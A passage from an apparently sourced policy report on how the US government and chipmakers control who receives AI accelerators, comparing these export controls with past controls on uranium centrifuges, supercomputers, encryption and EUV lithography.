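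Ansari rates shared control as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who would choose the members, how they would protect their keys or what should happen when one does not reply. A long licence period would give the members more time to resolve a disagreement before machines stopped, but a dangerous user's licence would also take longer to run out.

Sharing the licence key would achieve little if Aldine alone could still sign the Plover's firmware, because new firmware could change whose licences the chip accepts. The bodies that shared control of licences would also need a say over firmware updates, and their own engineers to read the code before the bodies signed it.

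## How do governments decide who may receive AI chips?

A government can control who receives AI chips by requiring sellers to get an export licence before they ship, and punishing those who don't. This does not require a special circuit in every chip. The United States has restricted AI chips in this way since October 2022, and its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It rewrote those rules three times between January 2025 and November 2026.

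### How a state's choice differs from a firm's

| | Hardware owner | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its property rights and contracts | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Criteria | Its own, within competition law | National security and foreign policy, as published rules define them |
| What the public sees | Whatever the owner announces | The rules, but not normally the individual licences |
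| Appeal | None, unless a contract or competition law gives one | To a senior official in the same agency, with very little court review |
| Withdrawal | The owner can refuse the next order | Officials can revoke a licence and restrict later use of delivered chips |

The government chooses buyers more openly than the firm does, but less openly than the table may suggest. The Act lets BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues the licences, change its rules without first asking for public comment, and BIS did so in January 2026. The files on each buyer are confidential unless officials or a congressional committee decide that secrecy is against the national interest.

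A government can also have commercial aims. According to JD Supra (2026), when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China, he attached a 25% fee for the US government. A security test would not normally include such a fee.

### The diffusion rule and its country tiers

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first attempt to decide how many advanced chips nearly every country could have. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

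989 × 16 = 15,824

The US Department of Commerce's interim final rule sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips, unless their parent company came from a restricted country. Officials would normally refuse licences for Macau and 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), and its government could raise this to as much as double by making security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

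That allocation equals about 50,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025 is about 35 times as much.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that any one recipient outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Very large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a trusted status that let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. For example, a company with a million such chips could install 70,000 in India, more than India's default allocation.

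Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. Meanwhile, the old rule was not repealed, and companies could not be sure which parts still reflected the government's view.

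### H200s for China

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on licensing some chips for export to China. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse these applications. They would now consider them case by case if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

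Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, since it has the same TPP as the H100. AMD's MI325X is barely within them, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is well over the limits.

An applicant also had to certify several things about supply, security and the chips themselves:

- The company already sells the chip in the United States, and exports will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American buyers.
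- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The volume cap favours chipmakers that already sell many chips in the United States. A company that has shipped a million chips to American customers may send 500,000 to China, while a start-up that has shipped 2,000 may send only 1,000.

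The testing rule also means that H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must enter the United States before going to China. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments to China from anywhere else, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The US government collects a 25% import duty when the chips arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government charges an import duty instead.

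BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. By May 2026, Reuters had reported that roughly 10 companies had clearance to buy the H200, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). On 7 November, the New York Times reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the detailed records on 19 November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about a quarter, although some of the other requests may still have been pending.

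Four large companies received approval to buy more than half of the total. Tencent and ByteDance could each buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and about 75,000 from AMD, the ride-hailing company DiDi could buy almost 100,000 from the two suppliers combined, and Alibaba could buy 75,000, according to figures from the committee and from Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The number 75,000 appears so often that officials may have capped how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, in addition to their published conditions.

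Chris McGuire, the former US official who also criticised the Megaspeed listing, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India. His figure is right for November, but only Tencent, whose share was about 17%, was on the list when BIS made the decisions. Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD joined it in June, as RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

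The records also show how much officials relied on the sellers' judgement. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk that someone would divert the chips as "low" in every application, according to the committee, but it alleges that some of Nvidia's applications involved companies that could be fronts for smugglers.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia told Reuters that it has since stopped the shipments (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

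### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting computing time in other countries. From October 2023, US rules barred sellers from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rules did not expressly mention rental. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips, which National Law Review links to data centres that rented computing time to Chinese customers.

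BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such rental. The limit above which a supplier needs a licence, described earlier as about 758 H100s, is 12 million TPP for customers based in China or another embargoed country. At the useful speed assumed in earlier examples, 758 H100s would need a little over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations:

10^25 ÷ (758 × 4×10^14) = 3.3×10^7 seconds, or about 380 days

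The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres would apparently stay below it. The company could use those chips to answer users' questions or run many small experiments, but it would find it hard to train one very large model because the sites could not share the work.

The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre in Japan that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory, even though the chips would stay in Japan. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those an online retailer uses to rank its goods.

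WilmerHale doubts the legal basis partly because BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, since the provider does not ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported the bill on remote access that Congress did not pass. It now argues that its 2023 wording covered some rental all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". If BIS is right, some cloud companies broke the law while following what they took to be official advice.

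The US government has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Another US licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates but exempts deals that involve only companies the US government has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

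The rule makes it harder for a foundry to produce advanced chips for designers in certain countries. Samsung and TSMC stopped some deliveries to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its country allocations, exemption for small orders and trusted status for cloud companies.

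### The bills in the defence package

Administrations can make and undo BIS's rules quickly, but Congress is now close to putting some restrictions into law. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed from a lawmaker, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report the next day.

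| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and limit remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, then impose US controls if they do not |

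The final text was not yet public on 4 December. Eastland reports that the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, describe it as permanent. Either version would apparently leave BIS free to approve H200s, because they are a generation older than Blackwell.

The MATCH Act has also become milder. An earlier version would have banned toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current one would require them to get US permission. The Dutch government still wants to stop the bill, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

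Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That estimate is probably too low, given Scott's agreement.

The bills' sponsors had an earlier setback in 2025, when a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies the right to buy AI chips before sellers could send them to China.

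### How public and private choices combine

An export licence does not oblige a chipmaker to sell, so a foreign buyer needs the agreement of both the government and the chipmaker. Suppose the government would allow a chipmaker to sell an accelerator to 12 companies in Malaysia, but the chipmaker has enough chips for only four. The other eight would get none despite the government's approval, and they could not appeal to the government against the chipmaker's decision.

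Sellers influence which buyers the government considers, because the seller normally applies for the license. If a seller does not want to supply a buyer, officials may never see that buyer's name. BIS therefore chose the Chinese buyers in the published approvals from customers that chipmakers and their distributors had already selected.

A company may not ship chips even when the government has approved their sale. BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200s for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, but Nvidia stopped shipping them and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia has not explained in detail why it stopped. The Chinese government may have been part of the reason, since its regulators were considering limits on H200 imports as early as December 2025.

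Firms can also be stricter than the law because they fear breaking it. This may help explain Nvidia's reported instruction to sell at least 51% of cloud services to non-Chinese customers. BIS says its older rules already required a licence when one Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia seems to have turned that single-customer test into a limit on all Chinese customers combined.

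Compliance costs add to the advantage of large buyers. If customer checks, legal advice and testing cost $300,000 per order (an invented figure), they would add 0.1% to the price of an order of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, but 25% to an order of 40. A seller that already prefers large customers because they are cheaper to support then has another reason to turn small ones away.

American companies have a further advantage in the five countries with the new licence requirement. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one build data centres next to each other in Johor, the American company can receive Blackwell chips as long as its supplier reports the shipments each month, while the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence. The exemption makes sense if BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but it also protects them from local competition. American companies are not exempt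 from the rule on rental, which also applies to the data centres they run abroad.

### When the state approves a whole package

Under the American AI Exports Program, the US government selects groups of suppliers. Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025 to promote sales of what the order calls the full American AI technology stack. A group proposes a package that includes chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming. The group also names the countries it wants to sell to and says who would own and run the data centres.

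The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The winners can get diplomatic help and access to federal loans and guarantees. They still need any export licences that the ordinary rules require, so the checks on buyers still apply.

The programme could help a country that has money but few engineers, because one group would provide everything. But it gives the group's leading members a lot of influence over smaller suppliers. If Aldine leads a package, it can choose which cloud company and which model developer join. A start-up with a better model may have to compete alone against a rival with government-backed loans.

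The foreign customer may also have less choice. A hospital network in Kenya might want Aldine's chips but prefer a model that local researchers have adapted to Swahili. The terms of the package would determine whether it could have both, and changing suppliers later would be harder if a single contract covered every layer. But packages are optional, and a government that dislikes the terms can order the parts separately.

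### Do the controls slow China?

There is good evidence that the controls keep Chinese companies from getting as many American chips as they want. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications, counted as one H100 each, would equal at least a sixth of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Companies probably would not have sought so many if Chinese chips had met the demand. The November rule has also had some early effect. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips.

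It is harder to show that fewer chips mean slower progress. Moonshot built Kimi K3, one of the largest models with published weights, while the controls were in force. But rented and smuggled chips may have helped Chinese developers, and nobody can observe what those developers would have built with unlimited supplies.

Critics argue that the controls speed up China's own chipmaking. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their accelerators after the first US bans in 2022, and that Huawei made significant progress with its Ascend 910C. Some US officials came to think that selling H200s could keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia while still denying them the best chips. Kessler made a related argument when the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and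 Security, 2026).

The timing fits the critics' account but does not prove it, since China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022. Selling the H200 might not have weakened Huawei much, because Chinese regulators were considering making buyers show that they were also investing in Chinese accelerators, according to The Information, as cited by Tom's Hardware. Too few H200s shipped to test the critics' argument.

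### What do other countries and researchers pay?

Some of the burden falls on countries that are neither China nor close American allies. The diffusion rule would have limited chip access for most of the world, but BIS never enforced it, so the 2025 protests were about expected harm. The November rule is narrower and already in force. Data centres in Southeast Asia may lose Chinese tenants, and their local owners must compete with exempt American companies.

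Licensing rules can also affect chip designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot use one of the two routes that let a foundry produce for them without a licence. Those not approved through the other route face immediate disruption. For example, an Israeli start-up with a finished design could miss a production slot at TSMC while officials consider its case.

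Some governments have responded with their own checks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could help persuade Washington to treat Malaysia as a lower risk. They would also give Malaysian authorities information about local AI compute that they might want for other reasons.

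The most important change for academic researchers may be the loss of the exemption for small orders. It let each recipient import about 1,700 H100s a year, far more than almost any university would buy. A Malaysian university that wants to buy 40 H100s now appears to need a licence, unless another exception applies. It can rent the same chips from an American cloud company without a licence, but it faces the limits of rented hardware described earlier.

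## What do controls on other dual-use technology show?

US export controls on AI chips are four years old, so it is too early to tell how well they will last. Governments have restricted other dual-use technology, which has both civil and dangerous uses, for much longer. This section compares uranium centrifuges, supercomputers, encryption and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because controls on them had such different results. For each, it covers who controlled the technology, how many outsiders they gave access to, who inspected its use, how it leaked or how others rebuilt it, and what happened to civil users.

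### Uranium centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type of atom that most reactors and some nuclear weapons depend on. A gas centrifuge raises this share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms move outwards. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a commercial plant connects thousands of them. Power stations mostly use uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235 and weapons need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

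West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and founded the company Urenco the next year. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on sensitive decisions, including any sale of Urenco's shares, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). The United States and France later signed separate treaties so that plants on their soil could use the technology.

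Most civil users of enriched uranium did not need to join the group that held centrifuge technology. A power company can pay Urenco to enrich uranium without owning a centrifuge, much as a cloud customer can rent an accelerator without seeing its design. By the end of 2012, Urenco had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market.

The most damaging leak came from inside the partnership. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week without official clearance, and returned many times with his employers' consent. *Part 1* (2021), a history of the affair, notes that the treaty should have required all three governments to approve a foreigner's access to such information.

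Staff at the plant asked Khan to translate secret German documents into Dutch. A Dutch official said that Khan used them to compile a complete list of the plant's suppliers, which he passed to Pakistan, according to Time's *PAKISTAN*. Pakistani officials then bought the parts through dummy companies. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because it showed which European firms could already make each part.

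Sources disagree about when the authorities should have stopped Khan. According to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology, Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he started work because he was asking about projects other than his own. *Part 1* finds no grounds for suspicion before 1975, the year he went back to Pakistan. A court convicted him of the theft, but the verdict was later overturned. In 2004, the Dutch government told parliament that the technology had apparently also reached Libya and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that Iran based its second generation of centrifuges on drawings and parts that Khan supplied.

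Urenco's governments now separate the use of a centrifuge from knowledge of how it works. The designs belong to ETC, a company that Urenco and the French firm Orano own equally. ETC supplies plants as "black boxes", whose operators run the machines but cannot examine them. Even Urenco and Orano run their own plants this way. Hibbs and Rengifo note a few exceptions, such as safety regulators who need some design details. Urenco and Orano also compete with each other, so the European Commission required them to keep their commercial data from ETC's managers.

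In 2011, the 46 governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on similar terms for exports, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). A country that wants an enrichment plant should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept international inspection. The supplier should seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20%, and should deliver the plant under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication". These are guidelines, which each government applies through its own laws.

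The host and its neighbours do not have to rely on the supplier to say how a sealed plant is used, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check. They can do much of this without looking inside a centrifuge, because the uranium-235 that enters a plant must also come out. Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium and reports 100 kg of product at 4.5% and 900 kg of leftovers at 0.29%. The inspectors weigh and sample the containers:

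7.11 kg of uranium-235 in = 4.50 kg in the product + 2.61 kg in the leftovers

If the two sides of the uranium balance differed by more than the measurement error, inspectors would ask where the rest had gone. They cannot use the balance to detect uranium that the operator never declared, so they also need to enter the centrifuge hall and check that nobody has changed the pipes. A participant in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recalls negotiating this kind of access with the centrifuge countries in the 1980s.

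*Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the black-box approach a viable way to use centrifuge technology without spreading it. China's case does not prove otherwise. China built its own new generation of centrifuges after a Russian-supplied plant started there in 2001, according to World Nuclear News' *China launches new uranium enrichment centrifuges*. But it had a centrifuge programme before the Russian plant arrived, so it may have developed the new machines without copying the Russian ones.

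Secrecy may have mattered less than its supporters think. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently. Most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb, which Kemp attributes mainly to their security, their ties to other countries and a shared norm against nuclear weapons. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) therefore suggests returning to institutions that focus on states' motives.

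Kemp's evidence does not show that the controls were useless. He accepts that technical barriers make things harder for states that run research programmes badly, such as Libya. The controls may also have delayed countries that eventually succeeded, but his list of those countries would not show a delay.

Members of a small group can also change how they use the technology. In June 2026, Urenco announced that the UK government had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence. British submarines use weapon-grade uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the Treaty of Almelo bans Urenco from making such uranium for bombs but does not stop the UK from building a separate military plant with the same technology. The treaty's inspection requirement would not apply to that plant.

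The UK's partners could block the supply of centrifuges by voting against it within ETC. The panel says such a vote would technically be an internal company matter, so it is unclear how much the public would learn. The Dutch government has already signalled its approval and says it cannot publish further details. The strict terms that Urenco's governments set for foreign customers therefore do not fully bind those governments.

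### Supercomputers

Supercomputers in the 1980s were single, very expensive machines, nearly all made by American and Japanese companies. India wanted at least two from the United States to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that the machines could also help design nuclear weapons and that the technology might reach the Soviet Union. The two governments argued for a year over safeguards for a $15 million computer before reaching a tentative agreement in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

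The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India and the United States signed the final agreements in October 1987, after India settled for a smaller machine than it had requested. India had asked for a Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, and the United States offered an XMP-14. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors and exactly the same technology (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The United States had limited how much computing India got, but not the type of technology.

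The United States also barred India from using the Cray for space or nuclear research. Such safeguard plans could put the supplier's engineers on site to control access and log the work. This was practical for one machine in one building, but it depended on the buyer letting the supplier in. In October 1995, experts from five US agencies voted against selling a Cray to Israel because it would go to a secret site. US officials later approved the sale for codebreaking, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

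India also decided to build its own supercomputers. In 1988, it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which in 1991 introduced the PARAM 8000, a machine that could do a billion calculations a second. Computerworld describes C-DAC's machines as typically built around standard components. C-DAC ran many ordinary processors in parallel on one problem, so it didn't need to design a processor as fast as Cray's.

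The project took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). This comparison undervalues the Indian project because C-DAC could sell copies of its design. It had sold 30 by the time of Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, four of them abroad. The ban on using American machines for nuclear and space work was meant to keep them out of weapons research, but it also led India's main atomic research centre and a defence laboratory to build their own supercomputers so that they would not depend on American ones.

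The US performance limits soon went out of date. In 1991, the government set a ceiling of 900 million theoretical operations a second, which forced Cray to abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The government withdrew the limit in 1993, after computers of that speed had become commercially available, according to Business Standard. In 1994, IBM installed a machine at the institute that could do 1.4 billion operations a second. Two upgrades in 1997 raised this to 5.8 billion, more than six times the old ceiling. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* criticises the US government for licensing computers to the institute after published reports had linked it to missile work.

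The controls delayed civil users and left them with poorer tools. Indian forecasters tried to move some of their weather programs from a Cray to three Indian supercomputers. Bhasin, who had helped move programs to one of them, PARAM, told Down To Earth that the results were inexact and the machine unstable. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that the program was written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both could be right, since a program tuned for one kind of machine often runs badly on another.

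The controls could also have affected researchers inside the United States. During the Cold War, officials considered how to keep Soviet-bloc visitors off supercomputers at universities and private companies. A record released by the CIA lists three options: a complete ban, enforced at first by refusing visas; a ban with some exceptions; or indirect access while the computer's managers monitored the work. The last option would have made university staff responsible for policing their colleagues.

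### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government limited exports of American encryption products, and for most commercial uses abroad it approved only those with 40-bit keys, which are strings of 40 ones and zeros. It could not stop people in other countries from writing their own encryption products, because much of the mathematics was public.

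A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995, researchers in Europe broke one in eight days using groups of ordinary workstations, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005). Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same workstations 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years. But in 1998, a purpose-built machine broke one in less than three days.

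The 40-bit export limit covered the encryption in Netscape's web browser, so the American company's foreign customers got a product that a few researchers could break. The limit did little to stop a determined criminal or government from using stronger encryption. It therefore mostly harmed ordinary users and the companies that sold to them.

The government also tried to let people use strong encryption while keeping a way to decrypt it. Under its Clipper chip proposal of 1993, every secure telephone would contain a chip with its own secret key. Two separate government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, an arrangement known as key escrow, and officials with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call.

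The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way around the Clipper chip's system for government access to encrypted calls. Each call began with a block of data that officials could use to identify the key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts on average. The two callers would then have strong encryption that the government could not read. An operating licence for AI chips could have a similar flaw, and a mistake in a chip's circuits can remain until the owner replaces the chip.

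*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze's later retrospective, covers the wider objections. Criminals had no reason to use a system that the government had announced it could decrypt. Companies did not want to buy expensive chips just as ordinary software was becoming able to do the same job. The agencies would also have had to protect an extremely valuable store of keys.

Sources disagree about when the Clipper scheme ended, partly because the government kept revising it. MIT OpenCourseWare says Clipper stopped being a serious proposal in mid-1994, and the campaign group EFF says 1996. Officials then promoted versions in which an approved private company would hold the keys. New America judges that by 1997 the evidence against any such scheme was overwhelming.

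The export limits lasted a little longer. In 1998 the government relaxed them for 56-bit products and for stronger products exported to certain users, such as insurance companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The final rules followed in January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry regarded them as a victory.

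*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor in ending key escrow was industry's claim that the scheme would slow American technology companies' growth abroad. Privacy campaigners and security researchers also opposed it, so it is hard to isolate one cause. Companies now make much the same commercial argument against compulsory tracking of AI chips.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

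Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced ones, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each costs around $250 million, and the largest weigh 180 tonnes. The machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, producing a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but EUV machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

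ASML sells its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to a handful of chipmakers, including TSMC, Intel and Samsung. The Dutch government licenses their export, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to keep them out of China. ASML says it has never sold one to a Chinese customer. No international body inspects the machines, but ASML has little trouble keeping track of them because they are large, only a small number of factories have them, and its own engineers help maintain them.

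Chinese chipmakers can still buy many of ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, though Dutch rules restrict some of these too. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, Reuters reports. Civil users elsewhere have lost very little, because hospitals and phone buyers need only the chips that the machines make.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers working under false names, had completed a prototype in early 2025. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how they worked.

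ASML has struggled to stop departing employees from taking their knowledge with them. It won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019, but he declared bankruptcy and continued to work in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters. As with Khan, the owner had given access to the person who took the knowledge. But even with experienced engineers and genuine parts, the Shenzhen team lacked mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

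The newest Chinese announcements concern the light source, which is only one part of an EUV lithography machine. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source, while the sources in ASML's commercial machines produce more than 600 watts. The real gap may be wider, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it is created, before the mirrors absorb some of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In November, another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop its own source. Its founder says the current prototype can already help inspect chips for defects, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian trade report.

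ASML's demonstration machines used sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and the company took another 12 years to reach commercial chips. At the same pace, a company with a 15-watt source in 2026 would reach them in about 2038. China could move faster because its engineers know that the method works and can study ASML's solutions. Its government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. South Korean experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. These forecasts are compatible because a laboratory could produce a few chips years before a factory could rely on the same machine.

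China has made more progress with older technology. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* that the country began producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026, with deliveries planned for that year. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The controls have probably slowed China's advanced chipmaking, as people involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters. They have also given China a strong reason to spend heavily on replacing ASML.

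### How do AI accelerators compare?

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Ease of copying | Detectability | Civil demand | Independent inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium centrifuges | Strong at first; weak since the 1980s, according to Kemp | Possible for most states | Low for a small hidden plant | Large for fuel, but few firms need centrifuges | Yes, by the IAEA |
| Supercomputers, 1980s–1990s | Strong, but gone within about ten years | Hard, until standard processors were fast enough | High for one large machine | Moderate: forecasters, universities, industry | None; sellers and US officials checked |
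| Encryption | None | Very easy | Very low | Very large | None |
| EUV lithography | Very strong | Very hard | High | A handful of chipmakers | None; ASML knows where its machines are |
| AI accelerators | Very strong in manufacturing | Hard for chips; easy for a finished model's weights | High for large clusters; low for small ones | Very large | Almost none |

Accelerators share lithography's bottleneck because chipmakers print the most advanced ones on ASML's machines. This also limits how much a hardware owner adds to oversight by restricting its licences. If Google licensed the TPU design to 50 companies, all of them would still need production time at TSMC or one of very few other foundries, where a government could count the chips.

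Khan's case is relevant to owners that rely on secrecy. Urenco had only three member countries, but subcontractors and their workers also had access to its secrets. Firms such as Broadcom and TSMC similarly have access to an accelerator's design, so the number of official partners is a poor guide to how many people could leak it.

Large groups of accelerators are easier to detect than centrifuges. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. Urenco could do 16.9 million units a year in 2012, so a secret plant could make one bomb's worth a year with about a three-thousandth of that capacity. At around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, typical of modern centrifuges, the plant would draw less than 30 kilowatts on average. The 10^25 training run described earlier would use about 9,600 Nvidia H100s for a month. At 0.7 kilowatts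 each, these would draw 6,700 kilowatts before cooling.

AI chips have no equivalent of the IAEA, whose inspectors make sealed centrifuges acceptable to countries that do not trust the supplier. A country that bought a sealed AI chip today would have to rely on what the manufacturer or the manufacturer's government said about what the chip reported and whether anyone could shut it down. Selling to fewer partners would not solve this problem.

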